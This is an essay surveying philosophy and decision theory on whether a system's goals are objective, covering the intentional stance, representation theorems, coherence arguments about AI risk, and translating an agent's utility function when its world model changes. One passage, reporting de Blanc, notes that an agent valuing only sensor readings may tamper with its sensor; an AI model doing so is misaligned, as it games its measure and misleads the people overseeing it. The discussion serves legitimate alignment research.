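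Wright later conceded a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. An electric current runs through a man gripping a pole and prevents him from letting go. His grip allows the current to flow, and he keeps gripping because it flows, but conducting electricity is not what the grip is for. Karen Neander avoids such cases by defining a part's function in terms of natural selection. Its function is whatever parts of that type did that helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the underlying genes. By this definition, a diseased heart still has the function of pumping, because the hearts it descends from pumped. The definition also has to specify which period of selection counts. Penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs were good for flying, so some theorists count only recent selection.

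According to selected-effect accounts like Neander's, a purpose depends on past surroundings, which may no longer exist, and not on the choice of any present-day observer. Two physically identical systems can therefore differ in purpose. Donald Davidson (1987) imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. On these accounts, the duplicate's heart has no function, however well it pumps, because the duplicate has no ancestors. If the accounts also cover thoughts, the duplicate has no desires, even when it walks to the fridge.

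Many people find this absurd. A defender can reply that the theory explains what purposes are, not how people recognise them, just as chemistry explains what water is. In Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, the liquid XYZ passes every everyday test for water but isn't water, because its chemical composition is different.

Even a known history of selection can leave open what a state is about. A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past it, and in its usual habitat many of these are flies. Experimenters can make it snap at pellets. Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the signal in the frog's brain. These helped the frog's ancestors only when food reached the stomach, so on her theory the signal means food, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. Neander looks at the mechanisms that produce the signal. These respond to small, dark, moving things, so on Neander's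 theory the frog saw the pellet correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't food. The same disagreement arises over whether the thermostat's goal concerns the temperature of the room or the sensor reading.

Fred Dretske found this problem in sea bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the Earth's magnetic field and direct them down towards sediment that contains little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. The bacteria have made an error if the magnets are there to indicate low oxygen, but not if they are there to indicate magnetic north. Adding a light sensor would not settle which, because the bacteria's state might then indicate "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing, here the lack of oxygen, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. No fixed list of signals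 could then be what the creature represents instead. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete when the creature dies, because it then stops learning.

Millikan and Neander each offer a principle that decides between food and dark specks. One of these principles may be right, so an observer may not have to choose.

### Self-maintenance and surrounding fields

Davidson's duplicate would breathe, eat and repair its cells like anyone else, so purposes might come from what a system is doing now. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* that a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organised system that in turn maintains the part. The heart pumps blood, and the blood keeps the heart muscle alive. They also require different parts to make different contributions. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air,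 but it has no such division into parts and therefore no functions.

By this standard, the duplicate's heart has a function almost at once, without a history or an observer. A household thermostat has no purpose of its own, because a warm room does nothing to keep the thermostat in repair. The standard is weakest on where the system's boundary lies. Sperm do not help to maintain the body that produces them, so a defender has to define the system broadly enough to include the next generation. If the only reason for doing so is that everyone already thinks sperm have a function, the system's organisation does not determine whether they do.

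In *An Externalist Teleology* (2021), Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea argue that guidance always comes from a larger field that surrounds the guided thing. They criticise Aristotle's view that an inner nature guides living things, while something external guides artefacts. A bacterium swimming towards sugar, for example, is inside a chemical gradient that extends far beyond it. If a current knocks the bacterium off course, it is still in the gradient and can turn back towards the sugar. The field therefore explains why the behaviour is persistent and plastic. Without the gradient, the bacterium wanders at random, even though its insides are unchanged.

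This theory makes purposes depend more heavily on physical surroundings than any of the other accounts does, and the gradient exists whether or not anyone observes it. But the theory explains how something is guided better than it explains what its goal is. Bacteria also swim towards some chemicals they can't digest, and the gradient doesn't show whether their goal is the chemical or food. Bedau's marble is again a problem, because gravity surrounds it and brings it back from wherever someone pushes it. Goal-directedness might come in degrees, with very little of it in the marble, but then the theory needs a way to measure it.

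### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett approached purposes through their use in prediction. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises his essay "True Believers", which he considered the flagship expression of his position. The essay describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's make-up, as in working out the path of a rock sliding down a slope. From the design stance, she assumes that the system will do what its designer intended, which is how most people predict their computers while knowing nothing about the voltages inside. From the intentional stance, she treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

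As a rule of thumb, an observer attributing beliefs and desires to a system starts with the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that it has had the chance to learn. If people are discussing AI in a pub while a television shows a football match, the football fans are more likely to know the score. The observer also assumes perfect rationality at first and revises downwards where necessary. For desires, the observer starts with what almost everyone wants, such as food, comfort and the absence of pain. jbkjr notes that this step is harder for an AI system, because nobody can assume that it wants any of those things.

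Dennett held that to be a believer is just to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance, that is, when treated as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Whether the stance works does not depend on an observer's decision to adopt it. Dennett therefore considered himself partly a realist about beliefs and partly an interpretationist, who thinks that beliefs are a matter of interpretation, like style or talent.

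A thermostat's goal is open to interpretation because it depends entirely on the mechanism's surroundings, and the link to them is easy to replace. An observer might say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But if she attaches the same mechanism to a float and a valve, it regulates the water level in a tank, and "too cold" becomes "too low". If she attaches it to an engine, it regulates the speed of a train. Nothing inside the mechanism ties it to temperature rather than water level or speed. Across all three uses, its states indicate only that something is too far in one direction or the other.

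Dennett then supposes that engineers give the thermostat several ways to learn about temperature, or a full visual system. It becomes harder to connect this device to a water tank without reorganising it, because it would detect the change and go into a different state. Each of its states works properly only in a very specific environment, and each environment puts it into a specific state, so fewer and fewer interpretations fit. Dennett sees no single point between simple thermostats and people at which a system begins to have real representations of the world.

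Richer connections to the world narrow the possible interpretations of a machine's goals, but they don't necessarily leave only one. Oscar's senses are far richer than any thermostat's, yet in 1750 they still could not distinguish H₂O from XYZ. Similarly, adding a light sensor to Dretske's bacteria rules out some interpretations but still allows "magnetic north or dim light". Richer connections make it less likely that two very different goals will fit the same machine, but they do less to separate goals whose objects affect the machine in the same way.

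### The lectern and the marble

A common objection to the intentional stance is that it makes everything an agent. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern in his lecture hall as an example. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does, so if correct predictions are enough to make something a believer, the lectern is one.

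Dennett replied that the description adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and the speaker chose the lectern's beliefs and desires to fit that fact. The intentional stance has to predict something that would be harder to predict without it. Bedau's marble also fails this test, because gravity and the shape of the bowl already explain where it will stop. The thermostat is a less clear case. *Agents and Devices* turned this kind of comparison, between explanations with and without goals, into a calculation.

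Dennett's example of a real gain involves superintelligent Martians who can predict human beings from physics alone, particle by particle. A Martian and an Earthling hear a woman answer the telephone. From her side of the conversation, they gather that her husband will be home within the hour, is bringing his boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to him.

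Dennett's test, whether treating a system as an agent improves prediction, depends on what the observer already knows. In a comment on jbkjr's post, Chris Leong describes a metal ball that moves as if it had a goal because a magnet is controlling it. An onlooker who can't see the magnet may predict the ball best by treating it as an agent. Leong objects that the ball is not an agent on its own, because nothing inside it models the possibilities and pursues a goal. Dennett can agree that the larger system of ball, magnet and operator is a better candidate, but then his test has to apply to where the observer draws the system's boundary as well as to how the system behaves. An observer who draws the boundary around the ball has a useful description, but it fails when the operator leaves.

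### Real patterns

Dennett returned to the question of objectivity in *Real Patterns* (1991). He describes pictures made by printing ten rows of ninety dots, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, and then adding random errors. Without errors, the picture shows a row of five black squares. Someone could send a picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or state the rule and list the exceptions. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, there are about nine exceptions. Each exception's position takes ten bits, so the description takes about 90 bits plus the length of the rule. If half the dots are wrong at random, stating the rule saves no bits.

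Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone has found it. This answers most of Bedau's complaint about undiscovered organisms, because their goals would be patterns that an observer could use and would exist before any observer arrived.

His other main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. People can build a working computer out of these cells, and in principle that computer could play chess. An observer can predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell, which would take a very long time, or by asking what a good chess player would do in that position. The second method will sometimes be wrong, but it saves a great deal of time. According to jbkjr, anyone who understands what a Turing machine is can find one in the grid, although they need a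 particular frame of mind to see it.

People can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines two observers, one using a simple rule with many exceptions and the other a more complicated rule with fewer. Both rules may save effort, and which is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. He accepts that the choice between them would then be up to the observer, and that there may be no deeper fact about which is right. The observer's options are still strictly limited, because most descriptions save no effort and are therefore bad, though more than one may be good. In another comment on jbkjr's post, Charlie Steiner makes a similar point about people, saying that the goals an observer finds in them vary with the environment and with what the observer hopes to get from the model.

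Dennett says that human behaviour contains an objective pattern, which his Martians miss even though they can predict people from physics without using the intentional stance. His view is easy to confuse with the more radical one held by jbkjr, who concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, and that a system stops looking like one once somebody fully understands its mechanism. The Martians seem to support jbkjr's view because they can predict people without mentioning beliefs, but it would be odd if a person's desires depended on how well an observer could predict her from physics.

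A reader, Gordon Seidoh Worley, went further and claimed that there is no observer-independent fact about what anything is. Another reader, dxu, replied under the LessWrong copy of jbkjr's post that this confuses what we can know with what is true. Even if nobody can be certain that the sky is blue, the sunlight scattered by the atmosphere may still have a particular wavelength. Worley's claim would also make the debate about agents pointless, because a thermostat's weight would depend on the observer as much as its goal does.

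### Predicting new situations

A description that has worked so far is usually good enough in everyday life, but Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on jbkjr's post that it is not good enough for arguments about AI risk. Those arguments predict that an AI system, once deployed, will do something new that leads to human extinction. The usual explanation is that the system will be goal-directed and have the wrong goal. If "goal-directed" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, this explanation is incomplete. The stance has succeeded in observed situations, none of which involved human extinction, and Shah asks why it should keep succeeding in one that does. He thinks the reason has to come from elsewhere, such as details of the mechanism, extrapolation from measured trends, or the inductive biases of AI systems (the kinds of solution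 that their training tends to favour).

jbkjr answered that observers can demand more of the stance than a good fit to past behaviour. They can require an intentional description to predict what the system does in situations unlike any they have seen. Such a description would probably have to mirror the causes of the behaviour closely, so building one takes further assumptions about the system's architecture and training. In jbkjr's view, these assumptions add to the intentional stance without replacing it. The stance explains what people mean by an agent, and so makes clear what else a risk argument has to establish. Shah agreed with all of this.

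Their agreement is compatible with Dennett's definition but shifts most of the burden of proof away from it. Dennett has no doubt that there is a pattern in people's behaviour, but he leaves open whether a matching pattern exists in the machinery of their brains. jbkjr follows him in treating the machinery as secondary to what an agent is. But the machinery is hardly secondary when predicting what an agent will do in unfamiliar situations. Someone who has opened a thermostat's case can predict what it will do when moved to the window sill better than someone who has only watched it keep a room at 20 degrees.

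## Choice theory and the options over which preferences are defined

Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, but he used the word "rational" fairly loosely. Choice theory gives it an exact meaning. Its main tools, representation theorems, show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. Every such theorem applies to a set of options that somebody has already listed, and the same behaviour can be consistent on one list and inconsistent on another, so the theorems don't derive a goal from behaviour alone.

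### What a representation theorem provides

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which assign probabilities to a fixed set of outcomes, and it has four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or to be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out infinite differences in value: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A to B when each is combined with the same chance of getting C instead. An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

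An agent's utilities can be derived from its choices. The agent described earlier goes right only if the probability of a good outcome is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds, it is indifferent between going right and leaving the world unchanged, so if the good outcome has utility 1 and the bad outcome 0, the unchanged world must have utility 2/3. These are the utilities 10, 0 and −20 on a different scale, since adding 20 and dividing by 30 turns them into 1, 2/3 and 0. Any two utility functions for the same preferences are related in this way, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The agent needn't know the numbers or calculate with them.

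The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) also derived the agent's probabilities from its choices. He set out a decision as a table with a row for each action, a column for each state of the world and an outcome in each cell. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. If she lives on it, the outcome is boat life with or without storm damage. If she stays in her home town, both columns contain the same entry, "life as usual". Somebody who would lie awake in her home town worrying about a leaking boat would need two different entries there. The theorem works with either table and doesn't determine which is right. According to *Decision Problems*, an agent's projects and its natural and social environment supply the givens of a decision, often including the standards for evaluating outcomes. If so, the agent's surroundings help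 determine what it is choosing between before any axiom applies.

### The last apple

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that one cannot judge whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. He imagines a dinner guest who can take the last apple or take nothing, and who politely takes nothing. If there were two apples, she would take one. If x is taking nothing, y is taking the first apple and z is taking the second, she chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. This violates most of the standard consistency conditions, including one of Sen's own, which says that an option chosen from a large set must also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. The inconsistency disappears if taking the last apple counts as a different outcome from taking an apple and leaving another.

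In another of Sen's examples, the list of options changes what the chooser believes. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He learns something about the house from the offer of cocaine, which changes his view of what having tea there would involve. The guest with the apples, by contrast, learns nothing new about apples from the wider list.

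Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, instead keep the apple as a single outcome and represent the guest's manners separately, as a list that pairs menus with options a norm forbids choosing from them. Her list has one entry, which forbids y on the menu {x, y}. They count choices as rational if some preference relation ranks whatever the agent chooses at least as high as everything else the norm permits. The guest's choices meet this condition with an ordinary preference for an apple over nothing, because the norm permits only x at the one-apple table.

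Both accounts fit everything the guest does at dinner, but they give her different goals. She doesn't want the last apple if it is a separate outcome, but she may want it and hold back if a norm forbids taking it. The accounts could predict different behavior when she is alone in the kitchen later, where the norm may not apply. So even her goal concerning an apple depends on which situations the description has to cover.

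Bossert and Suzumura don't restrict where norms come from, although they don't claim that every norm is desirable. Their method can therefore be used to excuse any pattern of choices, because someone can declare that a norm forbids every option the agent did not choose.

### How finely outcomes may be split

The philosopher John Broome raised the same problem about splitting outcomes in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, a circle that transitivity forbids. Maurice explains that sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but that it would be cowardly to stay at home when someone has offered him a mountaineering trip. He therefore treats staying at home as two different outcomes, depending on which trip he turned down. He can then rank the outcomes without a circle, from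 best to worst: staying at home after turning down Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

But this defence always works. Anyone who chooses in a circle among three options can label each outcome with the option it was up against. The three choices then involve six outcomes, and no outcome appears in more than one choice. Transitivity connects choices only through the outcomes they share, so it no longer rules anything out. Broome concluded that the axioms are empty until something limits how finely people may split outcomes. He proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but the day of the week usually isn't, so Maurice couldn't excuse a circle by pointing out that he made one of the choices on a Tuesday.

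Broome's limit requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and he used it to argue against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends moderate Humeanism against him. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, and so does not address whether that description is legitimate.

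If what matters to Maurice determines his outcomes, the list of outcomes is a fact about him and not an observer's choice. But an observer couldn't find out what matters to him by watching him make another choice, because nobody can offer him "home after turning down Rome" and "home after turning down mountaineering" on the same menu. The observer could ask him, but his answer would be evidence other than his choices. If Broome is right instead, the observer needs a theory of reasonable preferences. Maurice's goals would then depend on the observer if there are only opinions about what is reasonable, but not if there are facts about it.

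### Savage's small worlds

Outcomes can also be too coarse. A full description would specify everything an agent cares about for the rest of her life, and Savage thought it ridiculous to demand one before every decision. People decide within what he called a small world, in which each outcome groups together many detailed possibilities. In his example, a man chooses between a sedan and a convertible as though each were a definite prize, although how much he enjoys the convertible will depend on whether he gets a holiday somewhere warm.

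Suppose a convertible is worth 10 to a buyer in sun and 2 in rain, and she thinks sun and rain are equally likely. The convertible is worth 6 on average. A sedan is worth 5 in any weather, and having no car is worth 0. If she just has to choose a car, she should choose the convertible, and a small world with one value for each car gives the right answer. Now suppose a competition will award a car only if it rains, and she has to say in advance which car she wants.

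| Prize | One value per car | Separate values for sun and rain |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible if it rains, else nothing | ½ × 6 = 3 | ½ × 2 = 1 |
| Sedan if it rains, else nothing | ½ × 5 = 2.5 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 |

The convertible is the better choice under the coarse description, but the sedan is better under the finer one. If the buyer follows the finer description, she will seem irrational to an observer who uses the coarse one, because she has violated one of Savage's axioms. Under this axiom, someone who prefers a convertible to a sedan must also prefer it as the prize in any event that she thinks possible.

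A small world is safe if each coarse outcome has the same average value in every event that the decision might make it depend on. The convertible fails this test for rain because it is worth 6 on average but only 2 in rain. It passes for a fair coin toss that is independent of the weather. A convertible received only if the coin lands heads is worth 3, and a sedan received on the same condition is worth 2.5, whether the outcomes are described coarsely or in detail.

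In a small world, a buyer's choices can fit Savage's theory perfectly and still mislead an observer about what she believes. Suppose the convertible is worth 9 in sun and 3 in rain, and the sedan 7.5 and 2.5, so that the averages are still 6 and 5. In rain, each car is now worth half its average. Since the buyer thinks the probability of rain is one half, winning the convertible if it rains is worth 1.5 to her, a quarter of 6, and winning the sedan if it rains is worth 1.25, a quarter of 5. Her choices satisfy the axioms on the coarse description, but the theorem assigns her a probability of one quarter for rain. Savage knew this could happen.

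### Utility over complete histories

At the other extreme, outcomes can be complete histories of the world, and then every agent is consistent. For any policy that picks a definite action after every history, we can define U(h, a) as 1 if a is the action the policy picks after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so it maximises total utility.

The construction has to be changed if a run can end early. A policy that steps off a cliff at once scores 1, and the run ends. An agent that steps back instead scores 0 for that step, but it might score 9 over the next nine steps by doing what the policy would have done there. Giving no utility after the first departure from the policy removes this advantage. With this change, the broken thermostat whose output never changes and a robot that twitches on the floor both maximise expected utility. A utility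 function that gives 0 to every history is even simpler, and it makes every policy optimal.

This result matters for AI safety because it bears on what researchers there call coherence arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that inconsistent preferences lead agents into plainly wasteful behaviour, and that strong enough optimisation would remove any waste that people could predict, so capable agents should look to us like expected utility maximisers. People often concluded from this that such agents would pursue goals dangerously. Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function, so knowing that an AI system does this is no reason to expect dangerous behaviour.

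Richard Ngo examines the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go from there to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, the traveller has spent $150 to end up back at the start. But if outcomes are trajectories, or whole courses of events, the traveller may like going in a circle. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states rather than trajectories.

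Requiring agents to care only about states would also exclude sensible goals. Somebody might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to show whether that happened, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. The traveller also doesn't return to exactly the same state, but comes back slightly older, with new memories and perhaps a sunburn. Calling the trip incoherent requires deciding that these differences don't matter. Ngo thinks that people would have to sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important, and that the standard theorems no longer support the conclusion once they do. He later said he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

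Ngo raises the same difficulty as Broome, but Broome's solution is harder to apply to a machine. A human observer may have a fair idea of which differences could matter to Maurice, but an AI system might respond to differences that no person would notice, and doing so would not violate the axioms.

### Replies to Shah and Ngo

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) makes a fuller case in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also thinks coherence concerns an agent's internal preferences as well as its actions.

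In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something that looks worse than the original. A history-based utility function could rate this sequence above all others. But suppose the program's mechanism actually favours better memberships and more money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. The program, or whoever maintains it, then has a reason to change that mechanism, and Grace expects the changed version to pursue ordinary things like money more effectively.

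Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit there, while the second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but only the second is likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks outward behaviour is all there is to a preference. It gives observers something to look for inside a system, though Grace admits it isn't obvious what would count as a preference there, especially in an agent whose preferences conflict. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, but it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

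Others defend coherence arguments by appealing to training. If people train a program by grading its results, a program that uses up resources only to end up where it started will get low grades, even if its behavior could be described as satisfying a preference over trajectories. This is probably a better reason to expect goal-directed AI than any theorem. But the argument depends on the trainers' choice of which results count, and it applies only to the situations in which they grade the program.

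*There are no coherence theorems* disputes a different part of coherence arguments, the completeness axiom. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. She is not indifferent between the egg and the album, because then the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. She might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But she can avoid this without completing her preferences, by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Her choice between the album and the egg then depends on what she gave up earlier, so an observer who sees only the last swap could easily misinterpret it. A commenter replied that the case against completeness would have to be more compelling than this.

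Shah's own test for a goal is whether it helps predict what an agent will do in new circumstances. His *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches through the possible moves, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly and the other loses badly. Shah says that "following this particular policy" should not count as a goal, but that he doesn't know of a theoretical way to exclude it. Under his test, a goal depends on the range of situations considered. The utility function over histories fails this test because writing it down requires already knowing what the policy does after every history, so it can't predict anything new.

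### When choices and prices disagree

Specifying the outcomes might still not determine how an agent ranks them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They used pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value, one offering a high chance of a modest win and the other a lower chance of a bigger win. In one pair, the safer bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1, while the riskier bet wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. The expected values are $3.86 and $3.85.

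In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If both answers express the same preference, students should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of them put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They suspected, among other things, that the students had too little at stake or were bargaining when they named their prices. So they told one group that they would carry out one randomly chosen decision from each person. If that decision was a price, the experimenters drew a random offer and bought the bet for that amount if it was at least as high as the person's price. Otherwise,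 the person played the bet. Under this rule, people gain nothing by misstating what a bet is worth to them, because asking too much can lose a good offer and asking too little can mean selling for too little.

The reversals persisted when the stakes were real. People in this group chose the safer bet 99 times, and in 69 of those cases (about 70 per cent) they put a higher price on the riskier one, compared with 56 per cent without real stakes. When people with real stakes chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only about 13 per cent of the time, so careless answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

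Splitting outcomes could also remove this inconsistency, by treating a bet as a different option when someone chooses it than when someone prices it. Broome's limit makes that hard to defend, because the bet has the same odds and payments either way. A better explanation is that stating a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the win. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, tested this by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Someone who prices a bet above that sum but chooses the sum over the bet has overpriced the bet. They traced most reversals to overpricing of the riskier bet, and only about a tenth to circular choices.

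The people in these experiments may therefore have a fairly stable ranking that their choices show and pricing distorts. Or the method of asking may partly create the ranking, in which case neither response is the true one. Either way, two observers would record the same choices and prices, so the reversals are evidence that responses depend on the situation and not on the observer. An observer has to decide which responses count only when they want a single ranking for each person. Researchers who question language models about their preferences must make the same decision. The transitivity of people's choices is a reason to favour choices over prices, but prices are more useful for finding out whether a person will sell a bet for $5.

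## Goals when the agent's model of the world changes

The car buyer in the small-world example can switch to a finer description because she already knows what a convertible is worth to her in sun and in rain. An agent that learns something new about the world may not have such values yet. Its goal refers to items in its old model, and the new model may split those items, merge them or leave them out.

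### A corridor with an extra location

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent's world model, or "ontology", changes and its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc's first example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move. If its programmers replace classical physics with quantum physics, the new model may not contain atoms, leaving the utility function with nothing to apply to. Defining utility over sensor readings would avoid this, but de Blanc finds that unsatisfactory because the builders care about the region itself, and an agent that cares only about readings may tamper with the sensor.

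He proposes translating the utility function instead. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the next state. Suppose U gives the utility of each state in the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one. A state s in the new model then has utility U(φ(s)). If φ maps s to several old states with different probabilities, the utility of s is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability.

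To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map back, written φ⁻¹ though it need not be an exact inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of probabilities for what an action does in the old and new models. The product φ⁻¹T₀φ translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result there and translates it back, so it should be close to T₁. The same should hold in the other direction and for every action, and predictions of sensor readings from translated states should also be right. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

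De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five locations. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle location about equally between the old corridor's two interior locations. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which is what most people would expect.

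The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see it. Suppose the goal had instead been to stand in the second location from the left. With four locations, that is both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. With five, the second location is one step from the left end, and the third is two steps from the right end. De Blanc's φ gives the second location a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5, whichever goal the programmers had in mind. No method that uses only the old utilities and the two models can determine which goal they meant, because both goals assign the same utilities to the old states.

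De Blanc also observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends, but an agent that starts in the middle of the longer corridor returns there with a probability of only 0.28 and ends up in each neighbouring location with a probability of about 0.36.

He also acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, that it applies only to finite models, and that the calculation becomes unmanageable when those models are large. His program found several different solutions depending on where it started. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. The method is therefore far from handling his own example of temperature and quantum physics.

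### Two kinds of diamond

Suppose an agent values a diamond of a certain size at 1. It then learns that every diamond it has encountered is 99 per cent carbon-12 and 1 per cent carbon-13, a slightly heavier form of carbon. It needs a value *a* for a stone of pure carbon-12 and a value *b* for a stone of pure carbon-13. If the value of a mixed stone is the weighted average of the two, the old goal requires only that 0.99*a* + 0.01*b* = 1. Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, so the old goal doesn't determine how much the agent should value either kind of pure stone.

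| Values of pure carbon-12 and pure carbon-13 | Ordinary stone | Pure carbon-13 stone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0101 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 100 | 1 | 100 |

All three agents would pay the same price for any given item in a jeweller's window. Their preferences diverge once somebody builds a machine that makes pure carbon-13 diamonds. The first agent values these diamonds as much as ordinary ones, the second considers them worthless, and the third wants only them.

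If the two kinds of stone look the same to the agent and respond in the same way to its actions, de Blanc's method would choose the first pair, because both kinds would match the old state "diamond". This seems a sensible default, but the same reasoning would match both H₂O and XYZ with Oscar's old idea of water, and Putnam holds that Oscar wanted H₂O all along. On Putnam's account, a carbon-13 stone satisfies the old goal if it is the same stuff as ordinary diamonds in the respects that matter, and chemists might reasonably say that it is. The two approaches agree about diamond but not about water, so the choice of translation rule can change what counts as satisfying the agent's goal.

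### The pointers problem

An AI system that acts for a person has to translate between the person's model of the world and its own, even if neither model changes. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, described this difficulty in a self-published post, *The Pointers Problem*. He argues that human values are functions of latent variables, which are things a model infers rather than observes directly. People's eyes register light, but they care about the trees, cars and other people they infer from it. They also care how things really are, even if they never find out. For example, someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily.

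The inputs to human values are therefore not observations or anyone's estimates. Wentworth thinks they cannot be complete physical states either, because people had values before they had heard of quantum fields. That leaves items in people's models, some of which may not exist. A man who wants ghosts to be happy wants them to be happy in fact, not just in his opinion, but there are no ghosts for an AI system to help. Wentworth calls talk of "actually satisfying" such values a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

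He gives the example of an AI system that shows somebody pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks the worlds with mass graves in the news lowest, but she doesn't notice the graves that no journalist found. The system may conclude that she prefers massacres to go unreported. It could ask her to rank its possible actions instead, but she can't foresee all their effects, and her model may have no place for some of them, just as a medieval farmer's had none for genetic engineering. Watching her behaviour won't reveal how much she cares about people whom her choices never affect. If the system predicts the world with her model, its predictions will repeat her mistakes. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain the things she cares about.

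The example of ghosts is weaker than it looks, because a goal can remain well defined after its referent turns out not to exist, depending on how it enters the calculation. If the man values the total happiness of all ghosts, then in a world without ghosts the total is zero whatever anyone does, and the rest of his values can guide the AI system as before. If he values their average happiness, the average is zero divided by zero, and the goal is undefined. It may also turn out that he cared about his dead grandmother, and that ghosts were only his way of picturing her.

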